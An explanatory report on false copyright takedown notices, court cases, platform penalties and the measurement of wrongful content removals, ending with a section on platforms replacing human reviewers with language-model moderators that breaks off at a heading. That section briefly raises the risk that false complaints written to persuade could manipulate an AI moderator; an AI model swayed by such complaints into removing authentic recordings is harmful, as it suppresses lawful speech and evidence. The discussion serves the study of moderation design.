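The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) describes how YouTube came to remove Lenz's video. An assistant at Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, searched YouTube every day and listed videos in which a Prince song was the focus. The assistant's guidelines did not mention fair use. In June 2007, Universal sent YouTube a takedown notice listing Lenz's video and more than 200 others. YouTube did not restore the video after her first counter-notice, which lacked the proper statement about perjury.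 It restored the video in mid-July, after she had found a lawyer to help her for free.

The court held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice and is liable if it doesn't. It also held that judges can't overrule a sender who considered fair use and sincerely reached the wrong answer. One judge, dissenting in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial, because Universal knew it had not considered fair use and so knew it had no basis for the belief it declared. The majority left that question to a jury.

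No jury decided *Lenz v. Universal*. The two sides settled a week after the Supreme Court declined to hear Universal's appeal, according to BBC's *'Dancing baby' YouTube copyright case settled after 11 years*. Lenz said in the joint announcement on EFF's site that Universal's review process had become much better. The case therefore probably changed one large company's practice, but that took 11 years and a free legal team.

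The court rejected Universal's argument that Lenz had to show a financial loss, so a bystander who earns nothing from a video can still sue for a token sum. The court did not decide whether a winner can also recover the cost of the lawsuit, which matters far more to anyone who has to pay a lawyer.

### The council clips in Waltham

The volunteers of Channel 781 had a better case than Lenz in one respect, because they could point to a motive for the takedowns. Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC), the contractor that films the city's meetings for public television, had objected to the use of its footage to criticise local officials. The volunteers had also just posted a campaign statement by the mayor, which WCAC had put online by mistake. WCAC's notices against fifteen clips then shut the channel down days before the 2023 local election.

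The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the volunteers' suit in January 2025, but ruled against them without a trial on 18 August 2026. Goldman quotes its reasoning at length in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*. Chris Wangler, the employee who chose the clips, had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He wrote to a colleague that some short clips from Zoom meetings might qualify as fair use. He thought that videos copied "verbatim with zero editing or commentary" did not, and WCAC sent notices only against clips to which the channel had added nothing but titles and captions.

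The court concluded that no reasonable jury could find that WCAC had failed to consider fair use or to form a sincere belief. It followed the Ninth Circuit's rule and rejected a California decision that had accepted carelessness as enough. It called the volunteers' arguments an attempt "to smuggle an objective reasonableness inquiry" into a test of sincerity. It held that even a wish to censor would make no difference, because WCAC had considered fair use before sending the notices.

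EFF, which represents the channel, argues that the court should have required WCAC's belief that the clips infringed to be reasonable as well as sincere. Wangler had not considered that the clips were short parts of factual recordings of public meetings, and WCAC gave little or no weight to whether they harmed any market for the footage. EFF also argues that WCAC fails even the court's own test, because some of its statements suggested it thought people generally needed permission to reuse its footage. The court acknowledged that Wangler's analysis "may have been deficient" and did not find that the clips infringed.

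EFF's second argument seems the better one for an appeal. The statute uses the word "knowingly", which is hard to stretch to cover an honest mistake, but courts often leave it to a jury to decide whether a belief was honest. WCAC's best answer is that it spared some videos, which an organisation that only wanted to silence the channel might not have done. EFF said on 3 September that it planned to appeal to the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and is free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

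If the ruling stands, a police union that owned footage of an arrest could easily protect itself by having someone watch a short explainer, write an email saying that some clips might be fair use, and send takedown notices against the rest. In 2015, Goldman similarly predicted that a sender would escape liability by testifying that they had thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply.

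A few plaintiffs do better. In *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, Goldman reports that Alper Automotive proved its rival had knowingly misrepresented infringement in a dispute over stickers. Alper later kept its win on appeal. Another dispute, over city council videos, also headed towards trial. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos*, reports that the court accepted as damages the costs of a new website to host the removed videos, a consultant to prepare counter-notices, and lawyers' fees. An uploader who plans to sue would benefit from keeping receipts for these costs.

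A plaintiff who loses may have to pay the other side as well as their own lawyer, as in one case on Goldman's list where the plaintiff had to pay $91,000. Courts have also repeatedly held that Section 512(f) displaces state-law claims over false notices, so its weak federal remedy may be the only one available. The Diebold judge ruled this way, as did an Oregon court in September 2026.

### Senders who know they are lying

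The sincerity test does not protect someone who backdates a copied article or invents a company, because that person plainly knows the claim is false, though such people are hard to find. The statute requires uploaders who send a counter-notice to accept an American court's jurisdiction, but it has no similar requirement for people who send notices.

When Google sued over false notices in 2023, it had far more information than an ordinary victim. In its complaint, Google (2023) traced at least 65 accounts to Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who it believed lived in Vietnam. It suspected them of targeting more than half a million web addresses besides the 117,000 in the lawsuit. The targets were commercial rivals, mostly online shops selling printed T-shirts. The senders used false names and claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, among others.

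The men never responded, so Google's evidence went unchallenged. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment and permanently barred them from sending false notices, creating Google accounts or using Google's services to promote their shops. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that Google did not ask for any money, and doubts that the order will deter other scammers. The order would also do little to stop these two men from opening an account under another false name.

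Google obtained a court order against further false notices, which many plaintiffs can't count on. It had also sued for breach of its terms of service, a claim that a newspaper or a bystander can't make. In September 2026 a Texas court held that Section 512(f) allows only damages, though Goldman's list includes courts that have ordered senders to stop.

Google warns senders on its web form that a company once paid more than $100,000 over content that fair use protected. Google appears to be referring to the Diebold case, which is more than twenty years old.

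### The small-claims route

Since 2022 Americans have been able to take small copyright disputes to the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the U.S. Copyright Office. According to the board's *Starting a Misrepresentation Claim* (2024), a claim over a false notice costs $40 to file and another $60 if the case goes ahead. The claimant doesn't need a lawyer. The board can award up to $30,000, and it may count harm to someone's reputation or freedom of expression even if they lost no money.

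But the sender of a notice has sixty days to opt out of a Copyright Claims Board case, which ends it, and anyone who sent the notice as a pretext would presumably do so. The sender must also live in the United States and can't be a federal or state government body, according to the board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*. The claimant has to supply the sender's real name and American mailing address. The board is therefore little use against invented companies or a contractor in India. It may work against a local business that sent a careless notice and wants to settle cheaply, but even then the claimant has to prove that the business knew its statement was false.

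### What a false notice costs its sender

Suppose a businessman would pay $5,000, the highest price the contractor in the Monitori case quoted, to keep a video offline for a few weeks. Suppose also that the target has a 10% chance of identifying the sender and bringing them before a court, that 5% of targets who could sue do so, and that 20% of those win. The chance that the sender has to pay is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one in a thousand. If losing costs the $125,000 that Diebold paid, the expected cost is $125.

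Those three percentages are guesses, but the conclusion survives large errors in them. If each were twice as high, the expected cost would be $1,000. It would reach $5,000 only if senders had to pay in one case out of 25. The table changes one percentage at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

| Change | Chance of paying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | $125 |
| Platforms verify senders, so targets can reach 90% of them | 0.9% | $1,125 |
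| Courts also ask whether a claim was reasonable, so 60% of suits succeed | 2.7% | $3,375 |
| Suing also becomes cheaper, so 10% of targets sue | 5.4% | $6,750 |

Verifying senders helps more than any other single measure, but it isn't enough to deter this businessman. He may also hide behind the contractor and risk only the fee he pays.

Few people sue over false notices, because they would probably lose money. A bystander who spends $50,000 on a lawyer, has a one in five chance of winning, and recovers all the fees after a win should expect to lose $40,000. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, but people harmed by false notices cannot. The NO FAKES bill would set a minimum payment for false likeness claims, and Congress could add a similar minimum to Section 512(f).

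### Europe's rule on repeat offenders

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges all but the smallest platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, whether or not anyone sues. The platform must warn the sender first, and the suspension lasts for a "reasonable period". The same article requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material.

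A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see, without any real analysis, that it is unfounded. The notice that accused Press Gazette of copying an unrelated Verge article would meet this test, but WCAC's notices over the Waltham clips would not, because judging them takes legal analysis. A platform must also weigh the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person has sent, the seriousness of the consequences and, if it can tell, the person's intention.

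The word "frequently" limits the rule's effect on strategic complaints. Three accounts were enough to close Monitori's channel, and an account that has sent one false notice hasn't done so frequently. The rule would apply to such a campaign only if the platform worked out that one person controlled the accounts. It also applies to notices about illegal content, so the rule probably doesn't cover someone who organises mass reports under a platform's own harassment rule.

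Platforms must publish how many senders they suspend under Article 23, separately from the users they suspend for illegal posts. These totals don't name the senders or describe their targets, so outsiders can't tell from them whether any platform has suspended someone for making false claims against an authentic recording.

### Raising the cost without deterring honest claimants

A refundable deposit would work best against people who send false notices in bulk. At $50 a notice, the men Google sued would have had to put up nearly $6 million for 117,000 addresses, if each address needed its own notice. The deposit would hardly matter to a client already paying thousands of dollars. A photographer who sends two notices a year would have to put up $100 and wait to get it back. A record label that sends a million a year would have about $4 million tied up at any time if the platform held each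 deposit for a month.

The harder problem is deciding when a claimant forfeits the deposit. A platform could keep it only after a reviewer finds a provable lie, such as a false identity or a backdated original. Keeping it whenever the claimant fails to sue after a counter-notice would be simpler but unfair, because YouTube claimants hardly ever sue at that stage and many presumably have valid claims. An American platform that required a deposit, like one that required identity checks, would risk losing its safe harbor unless Congress changed the law.

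Section 512(f) already makes a liable sender pay legal fees, so the debate is mostly about which senders should be liable. Returning to the reasonable-care test from the Diebold case would help Channel 781. But a photographer without a lawyer could then have to pay a newspaper's legal fees for misjudging fair use, which judges often disagree about. Some photographers would stop sending notices.

A fairer rule would base the payment on the sender's fault. Senders who knowingly lie, or who never looked at the recording, would pay full damages and fees. Senders who sincerely but unreasonably ignored fair use would pay a fixed sum, perhaps $1,000 for each recording, and no fees. At that rate WCAC would have owed at most $15,000 for the fifteen clips. The rate would be enough to make a small organisation ask for advice before sending a notice in election week, without ruining someone who made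 one honest mistake.

Suspension is the easiest penalty for a platform to apply, but also the easiest to evade, because the claimant can open a new account. It works much better alongside identity checks, which make that harder. Penalties based on the number of false claims are unfair to honest claimants who send many notices. A film studio whose software sends a million notices with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes, while a company invented to remove one article makes one mistake, with an error rate of 100%. Platforms should therefore give more weight to the proportion of claims that are false, and to what the wrongly removed material showed.

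In the United States, a platform that stops reading a suspended sender's notices could lose its safe harbor for any that are valid. It can still withdraw the sender's access to fast, automatic removal and have a person check each notice first. An honest studio would wait a day or two longer for each pirated film to come down until its software improved, and a fraudulent sender would have to get every notice past a reviewer.

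## Measuring wrongful removals

A platform can penalise senders for their share of false claims only if someone measures that share. Regulators also need to measure how often the platform itself removes the wrong things. Published figures range from a few hundredths of a percent to more than 70%, sometimes for the same service, because they are based on different totals, cases and definitions of "wrong".

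Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. The company estimated that about one in ten of the posts it removed from Facebook and Instagram that quarter was removed by mistake, and that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second rate is much lower because it counts the same mistakes as a share of everything people posted, most of which was never considered for removal. The first rate measures how likely a removal was to be wrong.

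What counts as "wrong" can vary just as much. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its rulings, but that total includes cases that users won by default. The centre's 59% rate for a later period excludes those cases.

Averages can also hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's error rate held steady in late 2025 except for a "very brief period" when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals. Doubling wrongful removals for three days would raise a quarter's total by only about 3%, even if those days came just after a massacre.

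### Takedown notices in 2013

The most thorough check of copyright notices is now dated. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample of 1,826 from the 108 million removal requests that reached the Lumen archive between May and October 2013. They and a team of law students compared each claimed work with the page the sender wanted removed.

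In 4.2% of the requests, the claimed work clearly didn't match the targeted material. One notice claimed a song by the singer Usher but targeted the film "House of Usher". The press more often quoted the finding that 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity. About half of these (15.4% of all requests) did not clearly identify the work or the material. Others raised a possible fair-use defence (7.3%) or concerned something other than copyright (2.3%).

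These percentages are more reliable than some of the totals calculated from them. The study estimates 4.5 million flawed requests from the 4.2% share, with a range of 2 to 7 million, but that range uses a margin of error suited to a share near 50%. The usual margin for a 4.2% share gives a range of about 3.6 to 5.5 million. The study also reports 30.1 million questionable requests, but 28.4% of 108.3 million is 30.8 million, which is also the midpoint of its published range.

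A questionable request may still be valid, and Urban and colleagues say only that such requests would benefit from human review. But they probably undercounted questionable requests. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't see the targeted material, often because it was gone, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected, which presumably included many of the worst.

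The sample has a bigger limitation for research on suppressed recordings. Of the requests, 99.8% concerned Google's web search, and the archive received no YouTube notices. About two requests in the sample (0.1%) targeted news sites, which is too few to show how often people misuse copyright against the press.

The researchers addressed a similar gap by drawing a second sample from requests to Google's image search, which made up only 0.03% of the archive. A general sample of 1,826 would contain fewer than one such request on average. Of the 1,732 image requests in the second sample, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the 1,732, all probably invalid. Without that sender, the share raising serious questions falls to 36.8%, which is still above the rate for web search, where most requests come from automated senders.

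In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Karaganis concludes that people make worse claims than machines on average, and that automation does its damage by making it hard for anyone to look at the target. At the time, Google was acting on 97.5% of requests. TorrentFreak reports a lower removal rate for 2025, about 54% of the addresses Google received, mostly because another 35% were not in its index and 8% were duplicates. Google refused about 3% of all requests, or about 5% of those that concerned a new address in its index. These refusal rates don't show how many of the other 95% should have been refused.

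### False ownership claims on YouTube

YouTube publishes a figure much closer to deliberate abuse. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form to be "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership", as TorrentFreak reports. That was more than ten times the rate across its other removal tools. The latest detailed breakdown, in YouTube's report on the second half of 2023, looks like this:

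| Tool | Video removed | Judged abusive | Otherwise invalid | Removals met with a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise web form, for trusted partners | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

The web form's abuse rate is about six times that of the Copyright Match Tool, which searches for copies of a channel's videos. It is ten times the average for the other tools because that average includes the enterprise form, where YouTube found almost no abuse. Access probably explains most of the difference. Anyone can use the web form, and 295,531 rights holders did in 2025, while YouTube screens people to some degree before giving them the restricted tools.

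The 6% represents a large number of requests. Uploaders sent 267,000 counter-notices in 2025, contesting 9.9% of web-form removals, which implies about 2.7 million removals. If YouTube granted about the same share of requests as in 2023, it received about 3.1 million and rejected roughly 190,000 as false ownership claims.

All 190,000 abusive requests failed, because YouTube counts a request as abusive only when its reviewers recognise and refuse it. The three complaints that closed the channel of the Georgian outlet Monitori succeeded, so they would have been counted as ordinary removals in the first column of the table. The abuse rate therefore includes only the abuse that YouTube catches. It fell from 8.6% in the first half of 2021 to 6.17% in the second half of 2023, which could mean that fewer people lied or that their lies became harder to detect.

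The definition also leaves out people who misuse a copyright they own. The station in Waltham that sent notices against clips of council meetings had filmed those meetings, so its ownership claim was not false. YouTube has a separate category for requests it refuses because the sender did not adequately consider fair use or a similar exception. That category made up only 0.42% of web-form requests in 2023. YouTube also counts honest mistakes separately. It describes a news channel that supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file and ended up making claims against other broadcasters and NASA itself. YouTube would count that as an invalid reference file.

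YouTube acknowledges that some abusers of takedown requests are political actors trying to censor speech or companies trying to stifle criticism. It lists typical offenders, including impersonators, reputation managers and people who backdate copies, but it doesn't say how many requests came from each.

### Accuracy figures in European reports

The best public source on removals under a platform's own rules is the European Union, where the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Until recently each company chose its own indicators. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms did not explain how they had compiled their statistics.

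Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, uses a different measure for almost every service:

- **Maps:** People checked a random sample of users' contributions and found that the software had made the right decision on 88%, with a margin from 81% to 92%.
- **Advertisements:** Human reviewers overturned 0.17% of automated decisions.
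- **Shopping:** Account owners appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google reversed 71% of the original decisions in the appeals it closed.
- **YouTube:** Between 0.10% and 0.15% of views went to videos that broke the rules.

Only the Maps figure estimates how often the software is wrong. The Shopping appeals imply an error rate of less than 0.05% if every unappealed action was correct, or 71% if the appealed actions were typical of all actions, and neither assumption is plausible. The YouTube figure covers rule-breaking videos that people watched, so it measures what the company failed to remove. YouTube could halve it by removing twice as much, even if that included a great deal of genuine war footage.

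Since then the EU has imposed a common template. The first reports to use it, for the second half of 2025, had to give accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed posts that the platform was right to remove, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it managed to remove. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for the eight largest social networks. For five of them, the table adds a rough calculation of how many actions would have been wrong if the stated precision applied to everything the platform did on its own initiative under its terms:

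| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions, July–December 2025 | Wrong actions at that precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | 171.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% | 55.9 million | 1.7 million |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 258.7 million | 6.2 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 20.9 million | 0.04 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 30.0 million | 4.1 million |

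The last column is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the precision figures cover automated decisions, while the actions include some that people took, and many concern spam. But even at 96% precision, the remaining 4% amounts to many errors at this volume.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures, because it also counts every post that the software rightly left alone. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 while missing nearly half of the rule-breaking posts. For example, if 50 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 26 of them and one post that does not, its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, matching the figures Facebook reported. It has made 25 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 1.0000.

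Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the data of all eight platforms they studied, although the European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions on its own initiative, but the EU database, which should contain all of them, had 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to take literally, because Google says its software is the first to detect the overwhelming majority of violating videos. The company presumably counted something narrower.

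Platforms also have to break the figures down by official EU language. On Google Maps, 94% of decisions were correct in Greek, compared with 72% in Maltese. The requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Ukrainian, so a platform can comply without publishing anything about its accuracy on captions from Gaza, Sudan or Ukraine.

EU law does not define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, points out that a platform may calculate it from complaints, as the share of decisions that were not overturned. The platform could then improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

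One proposal is to use appeals only to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules, it has admitted a mistake. The number of such reversals can't exceed the number of mistakes, however few people appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of the removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000, or 4.7%. It has missed its target even if nobody checks the other 953,000. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for example because the platform restored posts as a gesture of goodwill.

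The European Commission counted 165 million internal appeals, and platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of them. If those reversals were correct, platforms made at least about 50 million mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes, because its users may not know how to appeal.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the auditors who produce a precision figure usually share the platform's rulebook and training. If a rule requires moderators to remove any close-up of a corpse, an auditor who follows it will mark the removal of a witness's film from Bucha as correct, and the wrongful removal will not lower the platform's measured precision. Automated measurement can have the same problem. Meta said in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure how much violating material people see on its sites. If a similar model also makes the removals, both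 may make the same mistakes.

### Do few disputes mean few errors?

YouTube offers its own evidence about Content ID, which is that uploaders hardly ever object. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, which introduced its first copyright figures in 2021, noted "low levels of disputes relative to total claims", particularly for automatic tools. As evidence that the system rarely errs, the argument needs three premises:

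1. Uploaders learn about the claims against them and know that they can object.
2. Those who receive a wrong claim usually do object.
3. The dispute process then tells wrong claims from right ones.

Uploaders usually find out about claims, because YouTube notifies them and, since March 2021, has warned them of matches during upload. But a claim can arrive years later on a channel its owner no longer checks, and many people who receive one don't know enough copyright law to recognise it as wrong.

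The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the weakest. Most claims only redirect advertising money. A channel that earns nothing from its videos loses nothing to such a claim, so its owner has no reason to spend time disputing it, even if it is wrong. Uploaders who do have something to lose may not dispute a claim for fear of a strike. EFF adds that professional creators can't move to another site because none offers a comparable audience. One creator who had already rebuilt a channel from nothing said he would do anything to avoid doing it again.

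The third premise fails because the claimant decides the dispute, and can reject a valid objection or let a valid claim lapse.

Dispute rates are still informative, and the best evidence for YouTube's argument is its own table of removal tools. The web form has the most abuse and draws the most counter-notices, while the enterprise form has the least abuse and draws the fewest. This pattern would not appear if uploaders objected at random, so objections seem to be partly linked to errors, and a platform could reasonably use dispute rates to decide which tool or sender to examine first. Dispute rates are much less reliable for comparing Content ID with the web form. A removal takes the video down and brings a strike, while a typical Content ID claim does neither, so uploaders are more likely to contest a removal whether or not it is justified.

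In the 2025 figures, uploaders disputed 12.84 million of 2.5 billion Content ID claims and won 67.42% of the disputes. That makes about 8.7 million successful disputes, or 0.35% of all claims, which is not necessarily Content ID's error rate.

The 8.7 million successes include claims that lapsed, so they are not all proven errors. If half were valid claims that lapsed or that a label dropped as not worth pursuing, only 4.3 million would be mistakes. Under the test Agarwal and colleagues propose, a lapsed claim does not count as an admission of error.

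The true error rate could also be higher than 0.35%, because that figure treats all 2.49 billion undisputed claims as correct, along with every claim that a claimant upheld against a good objection. If 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would add 24.9 million errors, nearly three times the number of successful disputes. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real*, read the equivalent figure for early 2021, 2.2 million, as a minimum number of unjustified claims and expected the real number to be much higher. It probably is higher, though the lapsed claims mean that 2.2 million is not a secure minimum. The outside audit that found Content ID claiming 45% of the material it should have left alone also makes a rate near 0.35% hard to believe.

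### Why suppressed evidence doesn't show up

None of these figures measures the share of removals that take evidence of misconduct out of public view. To count such a removal, someone has to establish that the recording was authentic, that it showed something the public had reason to know, and that neither the law nor the platform's rules justified removing it. Platforms record which rule they applied but not these other facts, and copyright notices don't record the sender's real motive.

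The categories that platforms publish are too broad to show how many authentic recordings were removed. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of that year, nearly half of them spam (10.9 million). Only 26,177, or 0.11%, fell under violent and graphic content, the first place to look for war footage. Other war footage may be among the 511,211 removals under the rule on dangerous organisations, together with genuine propaganda. Facebook also reduced the reach of 284,781 violent or graphic posts without removing them, more than ten times as many as it took down, and an audit of removals would miss all of these.

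A random sample of removals won't measure how often evidence is wrongly suppressed, because such cases are too rare. Suppose that one removal in 10,000 suppresses evidence. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 removals includes no such case is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. An auditor who reviews 1,000 removals will therefore usually find nothing and may report a clean result. But finding none only makes it unlikely that the rate is above about 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

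To have a 95% chance of finding even one wrongful removal, the auditor would need to review about 30,000 removals. Measuring the rate to within about 20% would take around 100 wrongful removals, and therefore a million reviews. At two minutes each, those reviews would take more than 33,000 hours.

Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 2,380 lost recordings on Facebook in the EU in six months, and any one of them might be the only film of a killing.

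### Designs that can find rare cases

An auditor can find many more suppressed recordings by sampling the removals most likely to include them. Suppose software selects the 1% of Facebook's EU removals that seem to show police, officials or armed conflict, which is 238,000 posts, and suppose these include 80% of the 2,380 suppressed recordings. About 0.8% of the selected posts would then be suppressed recordings. A sample of 1,000 would contain about eight, and the chance of finding none would be well under one in 1,000.

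Each sampled post represents 238 posts in the selected group, so finding eight wrongful removals implies about 1,900 in the group. The true number could be anywhere from about 800 to 3,800, but reviewing 5,000 posts instead would narrow the range to about 1,400 to 2,600. This estimate covers only the cases that the software can find. The true total will be higher because the software will miss recordings it was never trained to recognise, such as an audio file of a company meeting, so the auditor should also review some removals that it did not select.

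Gray and Suzor (2020) showed that outsiders can do something similar. They took a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained a language model to identify four kinds that often lead to copyright disputes, such as full films and sports footage. For each of the roughly 13 million videos it identified, they recorded whether the video was still online and, if not, what reason YouTube gave. Nobody seems to have published the same kind of study for recordings of police or war. It would be harder, because a bystander's video may have no title beyond a date.

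Reviewers of the sample should see the caption, the uploader's earlier posts and any complaint, but not the platform's decision. Some should come from outside the company, and some should know the country and language. Otherwise the audit will miss the same errors as the platform's own precision figures.

**Test uploads** show what a system does with a recording whose history the auditor knows. The audit of Content ID and the BBC's test with four videos from Ukraine both used this method. A stronger test would use matched pairs of authentic clips that differ in one respect, such as with and without a song in the background, or with and without a caption naming the victim. If the system removes 30% of one group and 10% of the other, about 60 clips in each group give a good chance of detecting the difference. The test shows what triggers a removal, but not how many such clips ordinary users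 post, so it can't give a rate of wrongful removals for the whole platform.

Outsiders can't test the complaint procedures in the same way, because sending a false copyright notice is unlawful even as an experiment. A platform can test its own procedures by adding invented complaints against its test videos to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers accept. This would measure the share of false claims that reviewers miss, which YouTube's 6% figure does not include.

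**Repeated checks of archived links** measure losses over time, and the work of Human Rights Watch and Syrian Archive shows that they are inexpensive. However, they also count videos that uploaders deleted themselves. In Gray and Suzor's data, deletion by the uploader was the most common reason a video was missing, ahead of closed accounts and Content ID blocks. To allow for this, an archive can also check a comparison group of links of the same age and from the same country on harmless subjects, such as cooking. If 11% of the evidence and 8% of the comparison videos have disappeared, only the three-point difference needs explaining. The archive should save the error message each time and ask the uploaders it can reach whether they deleted the post. The first check should come within minutes of posting.

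Reviews of repeat complainants sample senders rather than notices. A random sample of notices comes mostly from the largest senders, since a company that sent 10,000 notices will on average appear 10,000 times as often as one that sent a single notice. If an auditor instead randomly selects 1,000 of the 295,531 web-form users and reviews one or two requests from each, an invented company is as likely to be selected as a record label. Dividing the errors by the number of senders gives another rate, so the auditor has to say which rate is being reported.

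When a reviewer finds a provable lie in a notice, such as a backdated original, the platform should review everything else the same person sent, including notices that nobody contested. It can find those notices by linking accounts, as Google did before its 2023 lawsuit. This search reaches uploaders who never appealed, but because it starts with known liars, its results are a poor guide to the average notice.

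## Designing and testing AI moderators that resist misuse

Large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and often on images and sound, now make many of the decisions that an auditor would sample. Unlike an older classifier, a language model can read the rule, the caption and the complaint together and write out reasons for a decision. It could catch many false complaints that nobody has time to read. But people write false complaints to persuade the reader, which may now be a language model.

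### How much review platforms have handed over

WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported in May 2025 that Meta said language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools run on large language models.

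By June, language models had taken over half of the review requests that once went to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta wanted them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) draws on the same report but applies the target to nearly all decisions about posts and advertisements. The heise account is more specific, so the 90% probably leaves out some kinds of content.

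TikTok had gone less far, telling California's attorney general in April 2026 that it was "starting to use" language models (*California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report*, 2026). It already relied heavily on other software. According to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Older classifiers and matching tools may account for most of those removals. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

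YouTube has also moved away from human review. Google (2022) said that for most categories of content, models only flagged videos and moderators then decided. In the first half of 2025, Google processed 221,631 of the 741,820 legal notices it received about YouTube in the EU (30%) with no human involvement. It did not say how many of these notices a language model handled.

### What is known about their accuracy

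Meta says it compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently does better than current methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. That is a large improvement, but its importance depends on how often people made mistakes, which Meta does not report. If people were wrong 10% of the time, for example, the AI was wrong less than 4% of the time.

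Meta's other test results from March cover scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, but not footage of war or police violence. Yet Meta says AI is suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. At TikTok, the number of videos that human moderators removed as shocking or graphic fell by 60% in 2024 as software took on more of them. Both companies have a good reason to automate this work, since watching such material all day harms moderators. But Instagram removed Ihor Zakharenko's footage from Ukraine under the same category, and Google acknowledges that algorithms can't always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage.

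Meta's overall precision has hardly changed from the roughly 90% it estimated in late 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, by which time language models had reportedly taken over more than half of human review. The models may therefore be about as accurate as the people they replaced, but we can't tell from these figures, because they also include removals by older classifiers and Meta changed other things in the same period.

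The report credits language models with one specific improvement, a drop in nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in the six months after Meta deployed them. These figures don't show how many lawful pictures the models also took down.

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), tested seven moderation systems, a mix of general language models and specialised tools, on the same 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about whether a sentence was hate speech, and disagreed more about some groups than others. The models are now old, and artificial sentences are much simpler than recordings, so the study can't supply a current error rate. But it suggests that switching models can change a platform's rules in practice, even if its written policy stays the same.

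There is less evidence on how well AI moderators judge context. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They ask Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, but in October 2026 it was still asking the public for research on how language models handle video, audio and less common languages, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

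### What a language model could add

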